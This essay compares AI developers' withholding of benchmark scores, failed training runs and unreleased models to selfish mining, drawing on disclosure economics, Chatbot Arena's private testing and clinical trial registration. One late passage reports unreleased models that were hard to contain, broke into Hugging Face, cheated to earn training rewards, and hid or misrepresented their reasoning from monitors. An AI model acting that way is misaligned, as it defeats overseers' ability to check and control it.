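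Aviation has dealt with this problem for decades. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others in the United States have been able to report safety problems confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system, and the FAA, the country's aviation regulator, funds it and offers limited immunity from penalties to people who report within ten days. The FAA still warns that people report only some of the events they could, and that how severe an incident seems can affect whether anyone reports it. It therefore advises against using the reports to determine trends or how common different problems are, though they can still be very effective for identifying hazards.

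Individual reports can be wrong too. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder data. NASA does not verify or validate the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. A report is therefore a reason to look for evidence, which investigators may be able to find. Without a report, they have no particular event to investigate.

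### Rankings are the best case for the comparison

The comparison with mining works best when a shared evaluator ranks developers and first place is valuable. Only one developer can be first at a time, so a higher score displaces the current leader, which partly restores cancellation. The number of days in first place each year is also fixed, however many models developers submit, which partly restores the fixed total. METR's exercise, which tried not to invite comparisons between companies, had neither cancellation nor a fixed total.

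In an invented example, the best public score is 78 and developer A has a hidden model that would score 82. If A publishes immediately, its rival B needs 100 days to produce a model that beats 82. If A stays silent, B aims too low and releases a model that scores 80 on day 60. A publishes the same day and takes first place. B then needs another 70 days to beat 82, so it overtakes A on day 130 instead of day 100.

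If A already held first place with the score of 78, it stays first while withholding and leads for 130 days instead of 100. If another developer held first place, A leads for only 70 days, from day 60 to day 130, and would have done better to publish at once. A gains by withholding if this delays B for longer than A goes without first place.

As in selfish mining, A uses private knowledge of its lead to make B waste effort, and the timing of A's release matters. But B's score of 80 remains valid and may still attract customers, whereas a stale block earns nothing. A can also use its hidden model in the meantime. Most importantly, A's gain depends on the existing ranking and on how long A can delay B, not on A's size. A larger developer might have a hidden lead more often, but a small one with the same lead would face the same choice.

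## When does a developer gain by hiding evaluation scores?

In the invented race for first place, developer A hid a good score to slow a rival. The more familiar reason for hiding a score is that it is poor. Whether hiding a poor score works depends on what customers and evaluators conclude from a missing score. Economists have studied that question since the early 1980s, using models of sellers who know more about their products than buyers do.

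### Why silence can give a bad score away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined someone selling boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller knows the exact number. The seller may keep quiet but can't lie. If the seller gives no number, buyers conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples could have promised "at least three" and charged more. For the same reason, they take "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

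In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. Buyers assume that anything he conceals is very unfavorable, so he reveals everything.

Suppose every developer has a test score, the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and customers at first assume that a silent developer has the average score of 0.5. Every developer above 0.5 then publishes. The average among those still silent falls to 0.25, so every developer above 0.25 publishes too. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only the developer with the lowest score has nothing to gain by publishing.

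A developer's size makes no difference to this argument. Even Grossman's seller, a monopolist whom buyers will never deal with again, gains nothing from silence. The argument depends on disclosure being free, on buyers being able to check it, and on their knowing that the seller has something to disclose. Milgrom points out that his result also assumes buyers can verify the claim "I have reported everything I know," which an AI evaluator can rarely do.

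### When nobody knows whether a score exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers often withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change their company's share price but not its future earnings. His explanation was that investors can't be sure a manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news. Jung and Kwon (1988) extended the model in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), a common theme of later work is that unraveling fails when the audience doesn't know how much evidence someone has and that person can't prove they lack it.

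The same scores between 0 and 1 show how much a developer can hide. Let *p* be the probability that a developer has a score at all. A developer without one can't prove it, and customers know only that its score would be 0.5 on average. Developers with scores publish those above some cut-off *t* and hide the rest. Silence can then come from two groups:

- developers without a score, a fraction 1 − *p* of the total, with an average quality of 1/2
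- developers hiding a score below *t*, a fraction *pt* of the total, with an average quality of *t*/2

Customers can't tell the groups apart, so they judge every silent developer by the overall average,

[(1 − *p*)/2 + *pt*²/2] / (1 − *p* + *pt*).

A developer whose score is exactly *t* must be equally well off either way. If it did better by publishing, developers slightly below *t* would publish too. Setting the average equal to *t* and rearranging gives

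*pt*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0,

and the positive solution is

*t* = [√(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)] / *p*.

| Probability that a developer has a score | Cut-off below which it hides the score | Silent developers that are hiding one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

At *p* = 0.5, customers treat a developer that hides its score as if it had scored 0.41, so a developer gains by hiding a score of 0.2 and loses by hiding a score of 0.6. This is true whether the developer has 1% of the market or 50%, because the model's threshold applies to the score rather than to market share. The gain at 1% contradicts reading (a) of the original question, that a developer never gains by withholding when its share is below one third. The loss at 50% contradicts reading (b), that it always gains when its share is above one third.

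A reputation for building better models also doesn't change how often a developer should stay silent. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, from a course at Stanford, shows that if results follow a bell curve, the probability of disclosure doesn't depend on the curve's average or spread. Customers expect more from a developer with a strong record, so they also judge its silence by a higher standard.

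Size could still matter through *p*. Customers probably assume that a large company with its own testing department has run every well-known test, but find it plausible that a start-up has not. The large company's *p* is then closer to 1, so its cut-off is lower and it can hide fewer of its scores. In selfish mining, by contrast, a larger share makes withholding more attractive.

For the best-known tests, *p* may be so close to 1 that Dye's explanation hardly applies. Smith suggests that when a company clearly has the information, the cost of disclosing it is a more likely reason for silence. For example, publishing a score might require an expensive outside check or help competitors. If disclosure costs *c*, a developer publishes only when its score exceeds the value of silence by at least *c*. With evenly spread scores and *p* = 1, silence is worth *t*/2, so the cut-off *t* satisfies *t*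 − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*. If the cost were equivalent to 0.1 on the score scale, developers would hide every score below 0.2.

Real companies disclose bad news more often than these models predict, according to research on earnings forecasts that Smith cites. Managers may want a reputation for candor or fear lawsuits if bad news emerges late. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that uncertainty about the cost of disclosure can also, by itself, lead companies to publish bad news.

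### Picking the best of several tests

A developer with scores from several benchmarks, or from several versions of a model, can publish some and withhold the rest. *GardenBench* (2026), which introduces a daily test for language models, notes that developers often publish their evaluations selectively and that other researchers have measured lower scores than developers reported.

In a simple model by Milgrom, a buyer has time to take in only *k* of a salesman's *N* pieces of data, so the salesman shows the *k* most favorable. A buyer who knows *N* isn't fooled, because he assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one shown. Milgrom suggested studying cases in which *N* is random and the buyer can't verify it. That case is the relevant one for AI testing, because a published score doesn't reveal how many unpublished ones there are. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*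 (2026) models a case of this kind, in which the audience sees neither the undisclosed results nor the number of extra experiments.

Even if the versions are equally good, the highest score is likely to be too high. Every test has some random error, since a model might happen to get questions that suit it or voters who like its style. Suppose two identical models have independent errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. The difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of √2, and the average gap between them is 2/√π, or 1.13. The better score lies half of that gap, 0.56, above the true value. More attempts give a larger gain:

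| Versions tested | Average gain from publishing only the best score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The gain starts at the second test, so the table shows no minimum size that a developer must reach to benefit. A larger developer may be able to run more tests, but each additional one helps less. Testing 100 versions instead of 10 multiplies the gain by only 1.6.

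Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the gain. If every pair of versions has errors with a correlation of ρ, the shared part of the error moves all the scores together, so the developer can select only on the rest, which multiplies the gain by √(1 − ρ). The right value of ρ is hard to determine. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured it in five versions of a small model that took two tests. The typical correlation was about 0.9 when all questions counted equally, but 0.46 for the average of the two test scores, which is what a leaderboard would rank. The second figure is lower because the versions differed more on the shorter test, which had 1,319 questions against the other's 14,042 but counted for half the average and produced 91% of its random variation. By the simple formula above, the gain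 from testing 27 versions would be 0.63 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.9 and 1.47 at 0.46.

Outsiders don't know how many versions a developer has hidden or how correlated they are. Yang and Chen therefore calculate, for each assumed correlation, the largest number of hidden versions for which a published lead would still be statistically convincing. Under a range of plausible assumptions, picking the best of 27 related versions calls for as much caution as picking the best of 5 to 19 independent ones.

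The method was applied to 394 pairs of models with adjacent ranks on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on fixed sets of questions. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to show convincingly that it was better, even if its developer had tested no other versions. One of the other three leads would stop being convincing if the developer had tried just three versions. Selecting the best of several versions to submit could therefore easily have changed the order of most pairs.

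The gain also depends on whether the audience allows for selection. If everyone knew that a developer had tested 27 versions, they could subtract the expected gain from its score. If they instead assumed that every developer had done this, a developer that tested only one version would look worse than it was. People don't always make such corrections. In a laboratory experiment, *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2024) found that some recipients partly overlooked the selection, and that choosing which evidence to show often distorted communication more than concealing evidence did.

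### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of this kind is Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues analyzed 2 million user votes on 243 models. Besides the 27 private versions from Meta, they found 10 from Google between January and March 2025, one from the start-up Reka and none from academic laboratories. Meta tested another 16 private versions on the site's separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Meta then released a model that entered the main leaderboard in second place.

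They also tried the method themselves in March 2025, submitting two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B without telling the site they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. On Arena's scale, a 17-point lead means winning about 52% of direct comparisons, and a 38-point lead means winning about 55%.

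LMArena, which gave the lower score as 1054, replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. This is correct, but it doesn't address selection. The margins were about 21 points in each direction. If they are the usual 95% margins, the scores of two identical models would differ by 12 points on average, and by 17 or more about a quarter of the time. From noise alone, a developer allowed to keep the best score would gain about 6 points on average with two copies and about 22 with 27.

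The 38-point gap between the different versions is harder to attribute to chance. Their margins of error also overlap, but noise alone would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time, so one version was probably better at winning votes. A single pair isn't enough to show how much versions typically differ.

The two sides disagreed most sharply about a simulation of larger numbers of versions. The preprint by Singh and colleagues is inconsistent about the gain, which is about 100 points from testing 10 versions in its summary of findings but about 50 points from testing 20 in the main text. The slides for their 2025 NeurIPS presentation give neither figure, and present a simulation of two competing developers alongside the experiment with real models.

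In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena argued that the simulation just drew random numbers around 1200, so the result depended entirely on how widely the researchers spread them. The preprint now describes a different procedure, in which the researchers generate votes and calculate ratings from them as the site does, so they may have revised the simulation after the criticism. Using real Arena data, LMArena estimated that testing 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes would gain a developer about 11 points.

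LMArena's estimate and the experiment roughly agree, despite the dispute between the two sides. LMArena's estimate of an 11-point gain from 50 versions implies noise with a standard deviation of about 5 points. Noise shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so at 1,000 votes, the minimum the site requires, the gain would be about 19 points, close to the 22 points implied by the margins in the experiment. Both are far below 100 points. Selecting the best of 20 versions would yield 50 points only if the scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points, which would require real differences between the versions.

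### Luck and a better fit

LMArena itself distinguishes between lucky versions and better ones. A developer that picks the top scorer among several versions may get one that was lucky, better, or a bit of both. LMArena argues that luck disappears as new votes come in, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

Suppose a developer tests 27 versions whose true strengths on Arena have a standard deviation of 10 points, and that noise in the scores also has a standard deviation of 10. The scores then have a standard deviation of 14.1 points, so the best score will be about 28 points above average. Half of that lead comes from luck and half from true strength, so if the site tested the chosen version again from scratch, its score would fall by about 14 points on average.

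In 2025, LMArena planned to label a score provisional until it had 2,000 new votes after release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Under the current rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on April 30, 2026, the site marks the score of any released model that its developer tested anonymously as preliminary until "enough fresh votes" arrive, however many versions the developer tried. Developers may still test several private versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version at any time.

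The rule allows time for new votes to dilute the part of a model's gain that came from luck. Arena doesn't specify whether votes from before the release continue to count. A model with 1,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones would keep a third of its lucky gain if the old votes count and none if they don't. Either way, the developer keeps whatever it gained by finding the version that Arena's voters like best.

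That gain is legitimate if people use the score to learn which model Arena's voters prefer, but misleading if they treat it as a measure of general ability, since a version can win votes without being better at other work. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying of Llama 4 that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. A customer who saw all the scores together would have assumed that one model was good at everything.

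Private testing can also help a developer tailor a model to the test. Singh and colleagues found that entering three versions instead of one raised the share of the site's prompts they received from 5.9% to 19.4%. When they trained models on larger proportions of Arena data, the models' win rates on a related test, ArenaHard, rose by up to 112%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions judged by an AI model, so it doesn't show what would happen with Arena's human voters. The experiment is good evidence that such data helps a model on similar questions, but it doesn't measure how much the data would raise the model's Arena score.

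Singh and colleagues also point to a sequence in November 2024 that resembles selfish mining more closely. A Google model took first place on November 14, OpenAI overtook it on November 20, and another Google model regained the lead the next day. They consider this unlikely unless Google was testing several versions at once. If Google already had the second model ready, it may have released it in response to OpenAI, much as a selfish miner publishes a hidden block when a rival catches up. But Google could also have finished the model that week, and the dates fit both explanations.

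LMArena acknowledges that larger companies submit more versions because they develop more models, but the number also depends on a developer's strategy. According to LMArena, Cohere tested nine unreleased models in the first months of 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI, which are both much larger. Some of those nine were part of the experiment by Singh and colleagues.

### Removing the option to hide

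One remedy is to publish every score. Arena already does this for publicly available models, since a developer can't stop a test of such a model once it has begun. Singh and colleagues recommend extending this to private versions, so a developer could no longer retract a score after seeing it. Readers would then know how many versions a developer had tried and could discount the best score accordingly.

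A ban on private testing might discourage useful testing. Developers would be less willing to submit rough early versions if every poor score became public, and they would lose feedback that could improve their models. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) compares hidden and observable testing when someone other than the tester decides whether to keep a product on the market. Hidden testing helps the tester only if the decision-maker is already inclined enough to keep the product, and it sometimes benefits both. A ban would therefore not necessarily be an improvement. However, the two parties in Herresthal's model agree on what to do once they know whether the product is safe, while rival developers and their customers may not.

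Keeping a test's questions secret doesn't stop developers from hiding scores. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, recommends hiding the questions so that developers can't train on the answers, and publishing the test's design so that everyone can judge what it measures. A developer could still submit 27 versions to such a test and announce only the best result. *LLM Olympiad* (2026), which proposes a sealed exam for AI models, makes the same point about closed benchmarks in general.

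Registration deals with hidden results more directly. Before a test begins, the developer tells a public register which version it will test, on what, and which score will count. In Dye's model, this raises *p*. Customers who know that a test took place can treat a missing result as a bad one, and unraveling starts again. Raising *p* from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the cut-off from 0.24 to 0.09, and at *p* = 1 the developer hides nothing.

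A register also needs deadlines. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) studies people who choose when to reveal evidence. If the evidence is dated, they reveal bad news only after a delay. If it isn't, they may hold back good news so that it looks fresh later, even though publishing it would improve their reputation immediately. This second case is the closest that disclosure theory comes to a selfish miner withholding a valuable block, and reliably dating the evidence is enough to change the incentive.

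Cryptographic commitments can make dates and versions hard to falsify, and *TRUST* (2026) proposes a leaderboard that uses them. To make a commitment, a developer publishes a short code calculated from a file, such as a model or a set of answers. The code doesn't reveal the file, but anyone who later receives the file can check that it is the original. This prevents a developer from switching versions after a test, though it can't expose a test that the developer never registered.

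### What happened when medicine registered its trials

Medical researchers have faced the same temptation to run several analyses and report the best one. In 2000, the US government opened a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, where researchers now commonly state in advance which outcome their trial is meant to change.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the same US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%). If trial registration caused the drop, selective reporting had been making many treatments look more effective than they were.

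The comparison can't prove that registration caused the drop, because other things changed over the same period. For example, standard treatment for heart disease improved, making it harder for a new drug to show an additional benefit. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some alternatives. The proportion of trials that used a placebo had not changed, and industry funding was unrelated to whether a trial found a benefit. Registration plausibly explains a large part of the drop, but the trials don't show how much.

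Registering a clinical trial doesn't guarantee that its results appear. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due under US law. Only 41% had reported within the one-year deadline, and 64% had reported at all. Organizations that ran many trials were much more likely to comply than those that ran few, perhaps because they had staff to handle the paperwork.

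Penalties could improve compliance, but their effect depends partly on who receives the money. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) discusses a model by Dye in which a seller who hides bad news must later compensate buyers in proportion to how much they overpaid. Higher damages can reduce disclosure in this model, because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for a product they know little about, which makes silence more profitable. Later models add a reputational cost that leads sellers to reveal the very worst news. A fine paid to a regulator wouldn't compensate buyers, so it should avoid this problem.

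AI tests are also much easier to repeat in secret than clinical trials, which need patients, doctors and usually years of work. A developer can run a public benchmark a hundred times on its own computers, choose the best version, and only then register a test as if it were the first. Registration is therefore most useful when the evaluator controls the test, as Arena does with its voters, because every attempt must then go through the evaluator, which can count it.

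## Does holding back capabilities or failed training runs work like a private chain?

Hiding a failure or an unreleased model affects rivals more directly than hiding a test score, which mainly misleads customers. Rivals may keep working on something the developer already knows is useless or out of date, as honest miners do under selfish mining. In economists' models of research secrecy, hiding a failure can benefit a firm of any size, but hiding a success sometimes benefits only firms above a certain size, which depends on how the rewards are divided.

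### Why firms hide dead ends

*The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) models two firms choosing between two lines of research. The risky line may lead to a large prize, such as the profits from a new drug, or it may be a dead end. The safe line leads to a smaller prize that certainly exists. The first firm to complete a line takes its prize. One firm works faster than the other, each can follow only one line at a time, and neither can return to a line it has left. Successes are public, but a firm can't see which line its rival is on or whether the rival has found a dead end.

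Both firms start on the risky line because it is worth more on average. A firm that discovers that the risky line is a dead end switches to the safe line and says nothing. Its rival stays on the risky line, so for a while the firm has no competition for the safe prize. If it announced the dead end, the rival would switch at once. The firm therefore gains by hiding the dead end whenever the safe prize is worth anything after costs, and otherwise has no reason to hide it.

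When an AI developer hides a dead end, the work a rival wastes on it is the closest counterpart to stale blocks that withholding can produce. But a selfish miner has to release its branch to make rivals' valid blocks worthless. The rival's research would have failed anyway, and the firm that hid the dead end never has to release anything.

To see how size affects the gain, let *s* be the hider's share of the two firms' combined research speed, so that the rival has 1 − *s*. For illustration, ignore costs and set the discount rate, which makes later income worth less, at 0.1. If the hider discloses the dead end, both firms race for the safe prize, and the hider's prospects are worth *s*/1.1 of it. If the hider says nothing and the rival never leaves the dead end, they are worth *s*/(*s* + 0.1). The gain from hiding is the difference,

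*s*(1 − *s*) / [1.1(*s* + 0.1)].

A rival that never leaves is an extreme case. In Akcigit and Liu's model, the rival eventually reaches the dead end itself and switches, which reduces the gain to

*s*(1 − *s*) / 1.1².

| Hider's share of research speed | Gain if the rival never leaves (fraction of safe prize) | Gain if the rival leaves on finding the dead end | Second gain, relative to income from disclosing |
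|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.01 | 90% |
| 10% | 0.41 | 0.07 | 82% |
| 25% | 0.49 | 0.15 | 68% |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.21 | 45% |
| 75% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 23% |
| 90% | 0.08 | 0.07 | 9% |

(The last two columns slightly overstate the gain for the faster firm, because a slower rival may give up on the risky line before reaching its end.)

Firms of every size gain by hiding, so there is no threshold at one third or anywhere else. A dominant firm gains little because it would probably have beaten its weak rival to the safe prize anyway. A tiny firm also gains little in absolute terms because it works too slowly to make much use of the opportunity, but it gains the most relative to what it would earn by disclosing. This relative gain falls steadily as the firm gets larger, whereas selfish mining benefits large miners.

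Akcigit and Liu estimated the waste with figures chosen to resemble drug research. On average, the slower firm spent 9.6 months and the faster one 11.4 months on research the other already knew was useless. Secrecy raised the average research cost of a successful risky drug from $382 million to $499 million. When they reduced the safe prize to $1 after costs, the two firms together still lost $19.3 million, or 12% of what they could have earned by cooperating. By the formula above, without the simplified numbers, the slower firm would gain only about 19 cents by hiding the dead end.

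The longer the rival goes without hearing of a success, the more it suspects that the other firm has found a dead end. In the drug example, the slower firm at first gives the risky line a 17% chance of success. After 36 months without news, its estimate is below 6% and it gives up, even though the line may be good. Secrecy can therefore make firms abandon promising research as well as continue useless research.

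A single hidden failure probably harms an AI developer less than it harms a firm in this model, because AI developers can run many experiments at once and return to old ideas. A failed training run is also ambiguous, because the method might have worked with better data or without a programming error. A rival might therefore reasonably keep trying even if it knew about the failure.

### Paying for failures

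As a remedy, Akcigit and Liu propose paying firms to reveal dead ends. Each firm deposits money with a neutral third party. The first to prove that it has reached a dead end receives a payment from its rival's deposit, and both firms move to the safe line. The payments must be large enough that a firm gains nothing by reporting late and does better by reporting than by leaving the scheme and hiding what it knows. Each firm must also expect to do at least as well inside the scheme as outside it.

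If the safe prize is worth $10 million after costs, the smallest suitable payment is $4.7 million to the slower firm or $1.8 million to the faster one, depending on which reports first. These payments would prevent an expected loss of $22 million. The slower firm needs a larger payment because it faces a stronger competitor after disclosure.

The firms can't easily make such a deal by themselves. Akcigit and Liu cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's point that once buyers have checked a piece of information, they already have it and no longer need to pay. An evaluator that several AI developers trust could act as the third party.

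Akcigit and Liu don't present their scheme as practical, since the right payments depend on details of their model. The scheme also requires firms to prove their failures. A drug company can show test data, but an AI developer could train a model badly on purpose, collect the payment and steer its rivals away from a promising method. An evaluator could guard against this by examining the developer's logs and repeating the experiment at a smaller scale, though a small version of the largest training runs may not behave the same way.

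### Unpublished safety research

Failed training runs rarely become public, so it is hard to measure how much work rivals duplicate. More is known about unpublished safety research, which can also lead to duplicated work. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts, mostly from 2025, from current and former employees of leading AI companies.

Accounts of how much safety research OpenAI publishes conflict. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote that most of it went unpublished. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said the company published most of its research relevant to existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Steven Adler, another former employee, had met resistance when publishing research that drew attention to such risks. The *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. An Anthropic researcher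 said colleagues were generally free to publish, although teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

The essay suggests several selfish motives for not publishing. A company might want to be known as the only safe one, or to be ready before its competitors if the law becomes stricter. It might also hide a safety technique that is too expensive to use, to avoid criticism for not using it. But according to the essay, ordinary reasons are enough to explain most unpublished work. Writing papers takes time, and some findings would help attackers or make rivals' models more capable.

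None of these accounts links secrecy to a company's size. Employees of the same company describe its practices differently, which size can't explain, and the essay doesn't compare large developers with small ones. The evidence is anecdotal, and the essay is, by its own description, speculative in places. The evidence supports the claim that companies leave safety research unpublished, but gives little indication of how much they gain from it.

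One existing remedy is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which companies can share safety information. In March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed to use it to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities of concern. According to the essay, the public description of the agreement doesn't appear to cover techniques for making models safer.

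### How long to keep a success secret

Unlike selfish miners, who hide their successes, the firms in Akcigit and Liu's model announce theirs immediately. A firm that delayed would keep its rival away from the smaller prize but risk losing the large one. The model therefore explains why firms hide dead ends, but not why a developer would hold back a stronger AI model.

A developer can extend its lead by training one AI model after another in secret and publishing when a rival comes close, much as a selfish miner extends a private branch. But as in the invented race for first place, the hidden model is useful before its release, and releasing it doesn't make rivals' models worthless.

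In *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2016) ask how long a firm should improve an innovation in secret before patenting it. In their basic model, several identical firms work on the same innovation. After a firm makes a breakthrough, its version gains value, quickly at first and then more slowly. Its rivals can't see the breakthrough, and the first firm to patent ends the race.

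Waiting gives the firm a better innovation, but it costs money, delays income and allows a rival to patent first. The firm should stop waiting when

growth in value = research cost + *r* × current value + *N*λ × loss if beaten.

Here *r* is the interest rate, *N* is the number of rivals, and λ is the rate at which each rival makes breakthroughs.

Suppose that research costs nothing, the losers of the race get nothing, and an innovation's value grows with the square root of the time since the breakthrough. Also suppose that the interest rate is 10% a year and each rival takes two years on average to make a breakthrough. The firm should then wait ten months if it has one rival, but less than four months if it has three.

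The firm's size doesn't appear in the condition because all the firms are identical. If the firms differed in size, one that did more of the industry's research would face less competition and could wait longer, but a small firm would still wait for some time. Size would therefore affect how long a firm kept its innovation secret, but not whether it gained from secrecy at all.

Fear of being beaten can also make firms disclose too early. Hopenhayn and Squintani fitted a more detailed version of their model to the American seed-breeding industry of the late 1980s, and calculated that research periods 43% longer would have been best for society. An AI developer that releases a model before finishing its tests, because a competitor is about to release one, is under the same pressure. In selfish mining, publishing too soon poses no such risk to the public, because a block is complete as soon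 as a miner finds it.

### When rewards create a threshold

When a problem must be solved in steps, a researcher's research capacity relative to others can determine whether they gain by keeping results secret. *Re-incentivizing Discovery* (Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2016) models a project that rewards the first person to publish a solution to each step. Someone who solves the first step can publish it immediately, or keep it secret and start on the second while everyone else is still working on the first. If they keep it secret, another researcher may publish the first step before them and take the reward. A selfish miner with a lead of one block takes a similar risk.

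Let a researcher's share be their fraction of everyone's combined ability, which determines how quickly they solve each step. In a project with two steps, withholding the first solution pays if this share is greater than

(R₁/d₁) / (R₂/d₂).

R₁ and R₂ are the rewards for the two steps, and d₁ and d₂ are their difficulties, measured by the average time the same researcher would need for each. The threshold therefore compares the first step's reward per unit of work with the second's.

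If the steps are equally difficult and the second pays three times as much as the first, the threshold is exactly one third. Suppose the rewards are 1 and 3, and a researcher with a 40% share has solved the first step. Publishing earns 1 immediately and a 40% chance of 3, which is 2.2 on average. If the researcher withholds the solution, there is a 40% chance of solving the second step before anyone else solves the first, and then collecting both rewards. Otherwise the first reward is lost, but a 40% chance of winning the second remains. The average is

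0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1.2 = 2.32,

so withholding pays. A researcher with a 30% share would average 1.83 by withholding and 1.9 by publishing, and would do better to publish.

These results look much like those for miners with 40% and 30% of the computing power, but one third has no special status here. Other rewards give other thresholds, again for two equally difficult steps:

| Second reward, as a multiple of the first | Share above which withholding pays |
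|---|---|
| 1 | 100% (never) |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 10 | 10% |
| Only the second step pays | 0% (always) |

For longer sequences of steps, Banerjee and colleagues prove that immediate sharing is an equilibrium if no researcher's share exceeds this ratio for any pair of earlier and later steps. Rewarding each step in proportion to its difficulty meets this condition whatever the researchers' shares. Researchers of equal ability who share each step finish sooner than if they all worked in secret, by a factor proportional to their number.

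This is the clearest support so far for reading (c), that a size threshold exists but not necessarily at one third. As with pool fees, whoever sets the rewards also sets the threshold. The threshold arises because researchers compete for fixed rewards, only the first to publish each solution earns the reward, and a larger researcher is more likely to extend a secret lead before anyone catches up. A group that shares its results internally counts as one researcher, much as a mining pool can act as one miner.

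For AI developers, the threshold is probably low. Publishing a new training technique may bring some prestige, but most of the money comes from finished products, so the rewards resemble the bottom rows of the table. The developer can also use the technique in its own products without publishing it, which the model of Banerjee and colleagues doesn't account for. To encourage developers to report early signs of a new capability, an evaluator would have to reward the reports themselves, for example with faster access to testing.

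### Stronger models that remain unreleased

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November 2026 that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The report relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources, but public events also show how capable some of these models are. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Unreleased models also broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

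The sources said the companies had struggled to make their strongest models safe enough to release. The models were hard or impossible to contain in internal tests. Developers train them partly by rewarding successful results, and more capable models get better at earning rewards by cheating. Researchers had relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch cheating, but the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or misrepresented it.

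Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. They also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage. Anthropic had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

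These reasons for withholding are almost the reverse of a selfish miner's. Some employees feared that executives would put profits over safety and release the models, so a developer that withholds a dangerous model may be giving up income to protect others.

Safety and profit can also both be reasons to withhold a model. Mills describes some people who want the strongest models to stay inside the companies, which could sell products based on them for business, science and mathematics. A developer could then earn money from a model without letting outsiders use it freely, and competitors would find it harder to copy. In the earlier calculation for blocks with private value, the mining threshold fell to zero once a hidden block was worth as much to its owner as a published one. Similarly, a developer of any size would profit from hiding a model that earns enough in this way.

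When a developer doesn't release a model, an evaluator can't tell whether the developer is being careful, seeking an advantage or both. Direct access to internal models, of the kind that METR negotiated, would at least let the evaluator see how large the hidden lead is. Access would also matter for safety, since an internal model can cause harm without being released, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

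### Mathematics, where being first matters most

The comparison with mining is stronger when a developer holds back mathematical results. The first person to prove a theorem gets most of the credit, so a hidden proof can deprive a rival of the reward for months or years of work. Other mathematicians can check a proof, and a proof usually brings its owner little benefit until it is public.

OpenAI had many such results in September 2026. Its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published on September 21, announced that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems and resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe moving fluids. Training had begun only on August 28. A larger release followed on October 6 with OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints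 a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that the manuscripts covered 372 problems and that OpenAI withdrew the three because of errors. Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) reported that the model itself remained unreleased.

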